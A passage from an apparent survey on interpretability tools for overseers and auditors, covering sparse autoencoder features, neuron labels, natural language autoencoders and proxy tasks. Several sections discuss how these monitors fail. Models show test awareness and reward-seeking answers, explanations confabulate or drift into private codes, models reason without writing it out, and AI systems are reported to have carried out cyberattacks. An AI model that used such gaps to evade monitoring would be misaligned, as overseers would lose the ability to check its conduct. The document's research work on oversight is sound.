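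Still, workshops can reveal misreadings that fixed questions miss. If a questionnaire had asked the institution's staff which cluster a project belonged to, someone looking at the coloured regions could have answered correctly while believing that the cluster was a department. Benjamin and colleagues make much the same point about the pair that rebuilt the organizational chart. The two used the regions successfully in their tasks, so the overlay would have passed a usability test, but their acceptance of it had little to do with the data. Once a workshop has revealed a misreading, researchers can write a question about it and ask enough people to find out how common it is.

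### A workshop for auditors

The closest precedent is a study of overseers, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025). Its four workshops involved 12 psychologists and computer scientists with grading experience. Participants first had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading every answer, which they later said was inefficient. They discussed what they needed and built paper interfaces only after trying the task.

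Doing the job first evidently helped participants understand it. They asked for a clearer role and more insight into the AI's strengths and weaknesses, and one suggested that the role had been hard to keep to because they knew so little about the system. Two groups deliberately left out buttons for accepting or rejecting each grade, which would have invited them to regrade everything. But some participants also wanted the AI to behave like a friendly colleague, and Faas and colleagues caution that this may increase bias. Overseers' requests aren't always good for oversight, and the study didn't measure how many wrong grades participants caught.

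Auditors would need different exercises from the institution's staff. The four phases could be adapted as follows.

| Phase | Natural history staff | Auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Explore projects with the overlays | Examine several clusterings, some sound and some with planted faults |
| Enactment | Place two new projects on the grid | Predict where new items will land, then rerun the algorithm with other settings |
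| Reification | Build a model of the institution | Write up a finding with the evidence for it |
| Reflection | Add projects to another pair's model | Try to reproduce another pair's finding from the written record alone |

This design is untested, but planted faults would let the organizers count missed faults and false alarms, which none of the co-design studies above did. The faults could include a cluster of scans that all came from the same machine, or a set of clusters that k-means produced from evenly spread data. The auditors should write down their own judgments before discussing them in pairs, so that one person's reading doesn't hide the other's. The discussion is still worth keeping because *Better Together?* (2024) finds that explanations can support discussion and decisions in groups of novices.

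The last phase could also include people who must act on audits. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* followed this order, with 71 auditors testing an AI-assisted workflow before practitioners tried to interpret the resulting records. If a second pair can't reproduce a finding, the organizers learn what the record lacks.

A domain professional should be present to answer questions about the field. The auditors should request information before they see any overlays, and the organizers should record every request, including those the developer can't meet. That would reduce the designers' control over the options, and the unmet requests would show what the explanations leave out.

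The police project shows why auditors need their own workshop. Its tool kept a log of the weights and settings that users had tried. The analysts did not find the log particularly useful, so a team that listened only to them might have dropped it. But the project's board for security, ethics, privacy and law considered it crucial for court cases in which analysts have to justify their decisions. *Can AI be Auditable?* likewise describes access to system logs as part of what makes a system reviewable.

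Auditors who help design an explanation may find it harder to criticise that explanation later. Developers should therefore recruit different auditors for the design workshop and the audit.

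## How can the dimensions and features of a learned representation be shown?

Staff at the natural history institution could check the overlays against research projects they knew. Readers have nothing as familiar to compare with a learned representation, such as the list of a hundred numbers that an autoencoder makes from an X-ray. Someone has to work out what a dimension stands for and then find a way to show it.

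### Examples, rows of images and sliders

The simplest display is two groups of examples. For an autoencoder trained on X-rays, the developer sorts the scans by their value on one dimension and shows the ten highest beside the ten lowest. If all the high scans have printed text in one corner and none of the low ones do, a hospital's safety officer can see the difference without knowing what an autoencoder is. But examples can't separate properties that occur together. If the hospital prints such text only on scans from intensive care, the ten high scans will also show the sickest patients, and the officer can't tell whether the dimension tracks the text or the illness.

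A row of images can sometimes show what a dimension represents. The developer encodes one X-ray as 100 numbers, holds 99 of them fixed, and sets the other, dimension 37, to five or six values from low to high. The decoder produces an image for each value. If text gradually appears in the corner while the lungs stay the same, the dimension probably represents the text. Often both will change, because basic autoencoder training rewards only accurate reconstruction and doesn't require each dimension to represent a single property. The change may also depend on the starting X-ray, so an overseer should see rows made from several X-rays.

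A row can show only what the decoder can draw. A hairline fracture covers so few pixels that leaving it out barely affects the training score, so the decoder may omit it from every image. Some models have no decoder. PubMedCLIP, the medical image model from the first section, only turns images into numbers.

Sliders let the reader change every dimension and watch the decoder redraw the image live. The reader might find, for example, that dimension 37 adds text only when dimension 12 is high, which a row of images with dimension 12 fixed at a low value would not show. But a hundred sliders are too many to explore, since changing just two at a time, with five positions on each, gives 123,750 combinations. The reader can also choose combinations that no real X-ray has, so the developer should mark the range that real scans cover.

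### How a sparse autoencoder works

Rows and sliders are useful only if a dimension is a sensible unit to show. Many researchers think the individual numbers in a language model's activations are not sensible units, because each seems to respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a longer list in which almost every number is zero. The reasoning, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*, is that a large collection of texts may cover many concepts, but a single sentence usually contains very few.

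In a common version, the encoder, the decoder and the loss (the score that training tries to reduce) are:

- Encoder: z = ReLU(W(x − a) + b)
- Decoder: x̂ = Vz + c
- Loss: L = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The symbols mean the following:

- **x** is the activation, a list of D numbers.
- **z** is the new list of M numbers, one for each feature. M is usually larger than D.
- **x̂** is the activation as the decoder rebuilds it.
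- **W** and **V** are tables of numbers that the network learns. Each column of V is the pattern in activations that belongs to one feature.
- **a**, **b** and **c** are lists of learned constants.
- **ReLU** replaces every negative number with zero.
- **‖x̂ − x‖²** is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the rebuilt and original numbers.
- **‖z‖₁** is the sum of the sizes of the numbers in z, and **λ** sets how heavily this sparsity penalty counts.

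Suppose an activation is (3, 4), the constants are zero, and three features have the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The decoder can rebuild the activation perfectly as 3 times the first pattern plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the single feature. All three patterns have length 1. Developers usually fix the length because the network could otherwise avoid the penalty by pairing tiny numbers in z with very long patterns.

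Many recent versions drop the penalty and keep only the K largest numbers in z. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, used one that turns 768 numbers into 6,144, at most eight of which can be above zero for any one token (a word or part of a word).

Features can act as a kind of slider for text. Peng and colleagues recall that researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and used it to make a chatbot that mentioned the bridge in every answer.

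### How a feature gets its label

The sparse autoencoder provides the features but not their names. There are too many for people to name by hand, so developers usually have a language model do it:

1. They run a large collection of texts through the model and record where each feature fires, meaning that its number in z is above zero.
2. For one feature, they collect texts with high values and texts with low values.
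3. They ask a language model what the high texts have in common that the low texts lack. The answer becomes the label.
4. To check the label, they ask a language model which texts in another sample contain the concept, and compare its answers with where the feature fired.

This resembles the method for naming clusters and has a similar weakness, because the label comes mostly from the strongest cases. Kerrigan and colleagues show a feature whose highest values all came from news about the Space Shuttle. At lower values, it was also active on Star Trek and on the verb "shuttled" in a story unrelated to space. Another feature seemed to be about nuclear weapons, but its lower values covered international conflict more broadly.

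### What the label leaves out

A feature can also fail to fire on texts that fit its label. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) measures how often this happens. Tian, Tian and Hu gave a language model 15 short passages that made a feature fire and asked for ten new passages of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages on which it fires, much as a rule's coverage is the share of a cluster that it matches.

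In a sparse autoencoder with about a million features, most tested features did well. But of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for how well a label predicts when they fire, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer. A safety officer who used such a feature to count harmful requests could miss most of them, even though every example on the screen looked right.

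Some new passages failed to trigger a feature, but this doesn't seem to be because they differed noticeably from its real examples. Annotators, including at least one of the researchers, compared passages with a feature's real examples without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the passages that had failed to trigger a feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of those that had triggered it.

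One known cause is absorption. A feature for mathematics may not activate on a text about algebra because a separate algebra feature activates instead, and the training score is better when one feature is used rather than two. Larger sparse autoencoders, which have more of these specialised features, also had lower average sensitivity, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000.

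These averages may be too favourable. Tian and colleagues left out rare features and features that stopped firing when their examples were shortened, which removed 79% of the features in the largest autoencoders. They also tested passages that resembled the examples, not everything a label might cover. In early trials, adding an automatically generated description to the instructions made the new passages less likely to trigger the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general. Someone who reads only the label may therefore expect the feature to respond to more text than it does.

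### Would the same feature appear again?

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether features reappear when a developer trains on less data. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference version trained on 500 million. They paired the features of the two versions twice, once by what makes each feature fire (its encoder weights) and once by its pattern in the decoder. Two features match loosely if they are paired both times, and strictly if their similarity is also above 0.7 out of 1 both times. The table gives the results for two autoencoder designs on the language model Gemma-2-2B.

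| Training tokens | Loose match, BatchTopK | Strict match, BatchTopK | Loose match, ReLU | Strict match, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

A loose match is weak evidence that two features represent the same thing. In one such pair, the smaller version's feature was labeled as medical topics, particularly cancer, while its partner was labeled as mathematical expressions and code. Yet the smaller versions often rebuilt activations nearly as well as the reference, so a good reconstruction score doesn't show that the features are reproducible.

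Too little data may cause part of the mismatch. But in earlier work cited by Ghosh and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose kept the data the same, changed only the random starting values, and still got substantially different features. Gerasimov and colleagues later found that the unstable features contributed little to rebuilding the activations, which is somewhat reassuring.

An auditor who bases a finding on a feature should keep a copy of the exact sparse autoencoder used, because a retrained one may not have that feature. For the same reason, a hiring model may still use an applicant's first language even if the auditor finds no feature for it.

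Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are better for discovering unknown concepts than for detecting known ones. In one evaluation they review, which drew on 113 detection tasks, a classifier trained on features did no better than one trained directly on the activations in any setting tested. In another, asking a language model whether a text contained a concept worked better than using features. An auditor who already suspects that a model responds to printed text on X-rays should probably test for that directly. Browsing features makes more sense when the auditor doesn't yet know what to suspect.

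### Two interfaces for browsing features

SAEfarer, the tool that Kerrigan and colleagues built, helps users find features connected with a text classifier's mistakes. Their main example sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. The user can ask for features that tend to fire on science articles that the model wrongly files under business. Selecting one brings up:

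- snippets of articles that triggered it, with a coloured line under each word showing how strongly it fired
- a table of the model's predictions against the correct topics for those articles
- a chart of how the predictions change as the feature gets stronger
- a box where the user can type a sentence and see whether the feature fires

The box is the most useful part for someone who doubts a label, because they can write a case that the label covers and see what happens. The ranking by mistakes would not work for a clustering, because a clustering has no correct topics to compare with. Kerrigan and colleagues caution that a feature accompanying an error may not cause it.

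SAEfarer is for machine-learning practitioners and runs inside a programming notebook. Kerrigan and colleagues tested it only on five doctoral students who already knew about sparse autoencoders. The students gave it an average of 79 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which counts as "good". Several wanted to see whole articles, because they couldn't always tell from a snippet whether the model or the supposedly correct topic was wrong. Some features also failed to fire again when a user pasted in the snippet that had triggered them, because the rest of the article had influenced the result.

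*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes SAE Semantic Explorer, a tool that starts from a list of concepts. One list has 1,448 everyday things in 53 categories, such as food and animals. The tool finds features whose labels are close in meaning to each concept and shows how many are in each layer of the model. For a chosen layer, the user sees a list of categories, a UMAP map of the features, a second map called a ball mapper, and a panel with the details of any selected feature. Users can also search for concepts.

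The ball mapper partly makes up for UMAP's false gaps. It covers the data with overlapping balls of a fixed radius, draws each ball as a dot, and links two dots if their balls share an item. With a radius of 1, and choosing centres from the lowest number up, the evenly spaced numbers 1 to 6 need three balls: {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}. Each ball shares a number with the next, so the dots form an unbroken chain. With the same radius, the six bank customers at 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12 years form two separate pieces. A radius of 7 would join them, so the reader still needs to know which radius was used.

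Yan and colleagues designed the tool for researchers and illustrate it with examples rather than a user test. Starting from a list could suit an auditor, who might load the characteristics that discrimination law protects. However, the search relies on the automatic labels, so it will miss any mislabeled feature. A search for "fox" brought up features about Fox News. The list also limits the auditor to concepts someone thought of beforehand, which loses much of the advantage that Peng and colleagues see in sparse autoencoders.

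### Are single neurons readable already?

A neuron is a computing unit in a network that outputs a single number. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because of superposition, the theory that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and co-wrote some of the early papers that popularized the theory.

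Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative values separately and estimates that about 90% of these halves in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. About 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Most of the apparently random mixing comes from a neuron's function growing gradually. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one function and on how many weak activations to include.

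The main objection is that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks so. A famous neuron in an image model fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V-shaped outlines. This may be right, but a general enough description can make almost any neuron appear to have a single meaning.

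A better test is whether the description predicts when the neuron fires. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, reports 95% accuracy at telling passages that trigger a neuron from random text. This is strong evidence that the descriptions carry information, but random text is an easy comparison. Separating passages about Colorado from passages about Utah is harder. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

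In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap look at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" whether the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or the writer of the fourth Gospel. Its automatic label, which describes only when it fires, doesn't mention John. So a neuron can respond to unrelated texts and still have one consistent effect, and a label based only on those texts may leave out that effect.

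If neurons are readable, they have a clear advantage for auditing because they are part of the model itself. Two auditors who examine the same model will find the same neurons, whereas two sparse autoencoders may give them different features. The neurons' labels could still be wrong, and there would still be far too many of them to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many neurons 23 models need for each token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. This doesn't test whether each neuron has a single function, but it means an overseer could have a perfect label for every neuron and still need someone to choose which few to show. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nanda has a related worry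 that a neuron that is harmless by itself could be part of something dangerous in combination with others.

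## Can a model's activations be translated into plain language?

A feature's label describes one part of an activation in a few words, while a natural language autoencoder describes the whole activation in a few short paragraphs of English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the method and used it to examine Anthropic's Claude models. The method's output is probably easier for a non-specialist to read than any map or list of features. It is also easy to believe when it is wrong, because the wording doesn't show which sentences are false.

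### A round trip through text

A natural language autoencoder works like the X-ray autoencoder from the first section, except that the item is an activation and a passage of text takes the place of the list of numbers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes three copies of one language model:

- the **target model**, which the researchers want to understand and leave unchanged
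- the **verbalizer**, which receives an activation from the target model and writes an explanation of it
- the **reconstructor**, which receives only the explanation and produces an activation

Training has two stages. At the start, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never had an activation as input, so the team had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read snippets of text and list what a language model would need to keep track of at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to write these lists from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to reconstruct the activations from the lists.

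The second stage uses no ready-made explanations. The verbalizer writes its own, the reconstructor turns each one into an activation, and training adjusts both to bring the result closer to the original. For the verbalizer, this means reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out many outputs and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. The loss is:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstructor's version, and ‖h − ĥ‖² is the same reconstruction error as for sparse autoencoders. The average is over many activations and explanations.

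The team reports the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned this average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If returning the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. In practice, the FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

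Neither formula rewards text for being true or readable, so the verbalizer and reconstructor could have developed a private code. Some early runs without the first stage did produce garbled text. To check for hidden codes in the finished versions, the team paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. However, the writing quality declined steadily during training.

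### Rabbits, mice and Russian

In one demonstration, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it" by writing "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A rabbit was mentioned in the explanation of the model's activation at the line break, when it had not yet written any of the second line.

To test whether this part of the explanation mattered, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house". The reconstructor turned the original and edited explanations into two activations, and the team added the difference between them to the model's own activation, a technique called steering. This worked about half the time, producing endings such as "a ferocious mouse", though some completions were odd ("that of a mouse in a house of a cat").

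The result is good evidence that the model had prepared a rhyme and that the explanation reflected this. It isn't evidence that the rest of the explanation is accurate. The explanation quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, though no such line appears in the prompt.

Another experiment partly answers the further objection that adding "mouse" to an activation might make any model write "mouse". The model's instructions revealed that even numbers earned a reward, and a user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one. When the team changed only "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations, the model gave odd numbers much more often. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

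The Russian case is more useful to an auditor. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in a foreign language to prompts written entirely in English. In one case the model replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. The explanations referred to Russian well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka". The team checked this lead in three ways:

1. They replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still replied in Russian.
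2. They counted language names in the explanations for five conversations, in which the model had switched to five different languages. The language it would switch to came up persistently beforehand, while other foreign languages hardly came up at all.
3. They suspected that somebody had translated training prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

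Russian kept appearing in the explanations without prompting, so nobody had to think of the right question beforehand. The conclusive evidence was the faulty training data, which a non-specialist could understand without knowing what an activation is. An outside auditor would have needed access to that data to follow the same lead.

### Asking questions of an activation

An activation oracle is a model that answers a specific question about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" An overseer who already has a suspicion can ask about it directly. However, researchers can train an oracle only on examples for which they know the answer, and the wording of a question can suggest an answer. If someone asks whether the model represented the user as Russian, the oracle may just guess yes. An autoencoder is not given a question, so a mention of Russian in its output is stronger evidence.

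When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question raised or lowered the scores by about 10%. When asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a confident but made-up explanation involving memorable brand names. The team notes that it used a minimal training recipe, so better-trained oracles may be more reliable.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reviews evidence on both sides of this question. Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles could recover secrets that developers had trained into a model and that never came up in the conversation, so no one could have learned them by reading it. But Li and colleagues showed that a language model can pass existing tests of activation translators using only the text of the conversation, and that translations often reflect the translator's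 own knowledge rather than the target model's.

### How much do the explanations invent?

Confabulation is common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that verbalizers make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stays roughly flat during training. They looked for patterns by running the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary text and having a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract and judge every claim that the text could confirm or refute. They found that:

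- Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details. For a text on Korean historical records, an explanation might get the Joseon dynasty right but name a chronicle that the text never mentions.
- Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.
- Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking single claims.

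The team therefore advises readers to look for themes and repeated claims and distrust isolated details. Anthropic gives general readers similar advice and recommends checking any finding with independent methods. This advice is sensible, but overseers often need the details. Knowing that a model's activations relate to somebody's medical records is much less useful than knowing whose records they are. Repetition is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the same verbalizer wrote all the explanations from overlapping text and could easily repeat a mistake.

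These measurements cover only claims about the text the model had read. An overseer is usually more interested in what the model was planning or suspected, which no text can confirm. The team's best attempt to address this problem was to measure how often the explanations showed evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model represents its situation as a test. Such signs appeared in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, on 26% of the problems in a popular programming benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations.

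Nobody can check these percentages directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether they changed in the expected direction. The percentages rose when the team steered the model towards representing its situation as a test, and fell when it steered the other way. When the team rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, the percentages fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. The team concludes that the measure is suitable for comparing situations but not for estimating how strongly a model suspects a test. The measure also missed cases. In a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, awareness of the test appeared less often in the explanations than in the model's own written reasoning, apparently because the team had translated only 50 tokens of each long response. An overseer could use such a measure to follow a trend,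 but not to determine what a model was doing in a single conversation.

### Finding the right activation or the right account

In October 2026 Denamganaï tested whether an explanation contains enough information to tell a true account of an activation from a false one. The test used a publicly released autoencoder for the small open language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and one activation from near the end of each of 40 conversations. It treated the verbalizer's own explanation as the true account and compared it with up to eight others.

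In the identification test, the other explanations described activations from different conversations. In the discrimination test, they were copies of the correct explanation in which another language model had changed one claim. For instance, one explanation correctly described a user's question as about trademark compliance, and the altered copy changed only "trademark" to "copyright". A separate check discarded about half of the altered copies because their meaning hadn't really changed.

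The accounts were compared using the reconstructor rather than a human judge. The reconstructor turned each account into an activation, and the account whose activation was closer to the original was rated better.

| The true account against | Share of comparisons won | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts of other activations | 100% (320 of 320) | 40 |
| Rivals with one false claim | 60.2% (standard error 6.7%) | 35 |

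The 95% interval for the second result, 47.1% to 72.8%, includes the 50% expected from guessing, so the result is not clearly above chance. There may still be a weak signal, because edits that swapped a word without deliberately making a claim false scored 48% to 51%.

Denamganaï argues that the reconstructor is the most sympathetic judge possible, because it was trained alongside the verbalizer and compares each account with the real activation, which no human overseer can do. This is a fair point about how much information the explanation contains. But the 60.2% figure does not estimate how often a person would be fooled, since anyone who read the conversation would see at once that it was about trademarks. The test also relies on the verbalizer's original claims being true. If one was confabulated, a rival that changed it was no more false than the original, so preferring the rival was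 not a mistake. The results also come from one autoencoder for one small model, and larger ones may do better.

### Why a good reconstruction can contain false sentences

A description can identify the right person and still contain a false detail. Someone at a party looking for "the tall man with a beard and a red coat, called James" will find him even if his name is John. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead back to the right activation, but it doesn't test whether a version with a false detail would lead there too.

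Because of the geometry, a small mistake in an explanation adds almost nothing to the reconstruction error. In Denamganaï's test, the reconstructor typically missed the original activation by an angle of about 22 degrees. Changing one token of an explanation moved the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. In the same way, someone who stands 22 km due south of a town and walks 1.6 km east ends up only about 60 metres farther from it. A rival explanation with one false claim increased the error by just 0.06 degrees on average. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it far more, by 1.78 degrees.

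Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from a released autoencoder's explanations and changed each one to a false alternative. The reconstruction depended noticeably on only about 2% of the claims. The true share is probably higher, because this kind of test often misses information that is present. But paraphrasing an explanation left the reconstruction intact, while masking its content words ruined it, which suggests that the reconstruction depends mostly on the general topic. Many of the specific facts also seemed to be largely missing from the activation, so the verbalizer may have been guessing them.

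Denamganaï describes an experiment by Zhang and Turner that may be the most striking evidence. In the first stage of training, they gave one verbalizer deliberately implausible explanations to copy. By the end of training, its autoencoder had an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard one. A language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard version, which had scored 21% before the second stage. The language model's judgments may be wrong, but an auditor who saw only the two reconstruction scores would have had almost no reason to prefer one autoencoder over the other.

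False wording can even help the reconstruction. In Dingeto's experiments on artificial stories and marketplace scenes whose contents were known exactly, all five standard training runs produced private codes. For example, the verbalizer might always write "red" for a blue mirror, and the reconstructor would learn to read it as blue. A separately trained reconstructor didn't read the words this way. Denamganaï found little sign of private codes in the Qwen autoencoder, where a typical paraphrase by an outside model did little damage to the reconstruction. But about 5% of the paraphrases did much more damage, and it was impossible to tell which ones by reading them.

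### The remedies proposed in 2026

Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, has the reconstructor model the whole range of activations that would fit an explanation, instead of predicting a single activation. To see why this could help, suppose an activation is a single number. One explanation fits 4 and 6 equally often. Another fits 5 in six cases out of eight, and 3 and 7 in one case each. The best single guess is 5 for both, with an average squared error of 1, so ordinary training can't distinguish the two explanations, but modeling the full range can.

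On three families of open models, Chen's method produced explanations as useful as those from standard training, with a smaller increase in confabulation. Chen found that standard training increases unsupported details, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed flat. The two teams used different models and measures, so both may be right. Explanations produced with Chen's method still contain some false claims.

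In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) give the autoencoder input from several layers of the network and several positions in the text. Their changes reduced false claims and improved results on tasks modelled on audits, such as catching a fabrication that the model hadn't disclosed. They also found that every score improved early in training, but that long training could make some of the audit scores worse. A developer who trains until the reconstruction stops improving may therefore get a worse tool for auditors.

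In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use one model to try to rebuild the source text from the activation, and a separate model to answer questions using only the rebuilt text. A reader can compare the rebuilt text with the original and see exactly what is wrong. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the method scored 0.61 out of 1 for recovering information, against 0.49 for the best competing method. The main comparison covers activation oracles and similar question-answering methods but not natural language autoencoders, and the source texts were at most 64 tokens long. In 28% of the rebuilt texts, at least half of the short word sequences were repeats. Overseers usually already have the text that the model read, so rebuilding it is more useful for testing a translator than for learning what the model was doing.

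Dingeto's remedy is the most demanding because it trains the target model itself to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. In the artificial scenes, new verbalizers then stated those facts correctly almost every time. On Pythia-160M, a real but very small language model, they did so only 44% to 46% of the time, compared with close to zero without the remedy. Someone has to choose the facts before the developer does this training, so the remedy doesn't help an auditor examining a model that is already in use.

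Denamganaï proposes a more direct solution, adding false rivals to the training and rewarding explanations that rule them out. Reliable rivals are hard to write for claims about a model's intentions, because nobody knows what the model actually intends. Denamganaï suggests creating the intention first, for example by steering the model or training it to pursue a known goal, and then checking whether it appears in the explanation. Both ideas are untested, but the second would at least test claims about intentions, which matter most for oversight. Until such tests exist, a developer who gives an auditor translated activations should report how often the translations make false claims, as well as how accurately the activations can be reconstructed from them.

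### Where developers stand

Anthropic is using these methods despite their faults. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had shifted away from its long-term goal of fully explaining how neural networks work. The team now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

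One reason is that overseers may soon learn less from what models write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Another reason is that AI systems have misbehaved, including by carrying out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and developers need to find the causes and explain them clearly to the public.

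Lindsey describes translating activations into text as a tractable approach, and Anthropic now monitors its deployed models using tools that do this. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

The computation required also limits how much can be translated. A natural language autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for every activation it translates, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to translate every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Someone therefore has to choose which parts of a long transcript to translate, and an auditor should ask how they chose.

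## How do researchers test whether a person has understood?

A rule, a map or a translated activation only helps an auditor who draws the right conclusions from it. Researchers can rarely watch auditors at work for long enough to check this, so they measure understanding with simplified exercises called proxy tasks instead. No standard proxy task exists for unsupervised models, and Schlegel and colleagues write that the field still has to develop clear measures of faithfulness for explanations of clusters. A later section discusses whether people who do well at a proxy task also do well at oversight.

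The tasks in the table demand more of the person from top to bottom.

| Task | What the person does | Where the right answer comes from | How to do well without understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Scores an explanation, for instance from 1 to 7 | There is none | Like a clear explanation of a bad model |
| Spotting an intruder | Picks out the item that doesn't belong in a group | The researcher, who planted it | Know the subject well |
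| Predicting | Works out how the model will treat a new item | The model | Eliminate the wrong option |
| Steering | Adjusts the model until its output matches a target | The target | Use trial and error |

### Rating an explanation

Ratings, such as those Ofek collected for Cluster-Explorer, are quick to gather, but they mostly measure what people like. Researchers who rate the output of their own method also have a reason to be generous. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students with no specialized knowledge of the field each spent about two hours scoring the features and neurons of image models.

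Hints can influence a rating too. In *VITAL* (2025), 58 participants did three exercises with feature visualizations, which are artificial images generated to make one unit of an image network respond as strongly as possible. They rated how well an image matched a given word, rated how well images matched photographs that activate the same unit, and described an image in their own words. The researchers note that the first exercise has the largest bias, because the word reveals what the image is meant to show. Someone who has just read "violin" will probably find a violin in a blur of brown curves. Describing the image without a hint is harder, but it is closer to an auditor's situation, since there may be nobody who can tell the auditor what a unit stands for.

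Collecting many ratings doesn't have to cost much. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, judged 1,000 pairs of a neuron and a machine-written description for $720. Methods that used language models to write the descriptions did no better overall than simpler methods. Some of the language models' descriptions were very accurate and detailed, but their quality varied more, so a developer could easily pick a few impressive examples that don't represent the rest.

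### Spotting the intruder

A topic model is an unsupervised model that finds themes in a collection of documents. It represents each theme, or topic, as a list of words with probabilities, and each document as a mixture of topics. Readers usually see only a topic's most probable words and have to decide whether those words form a coherent theme.

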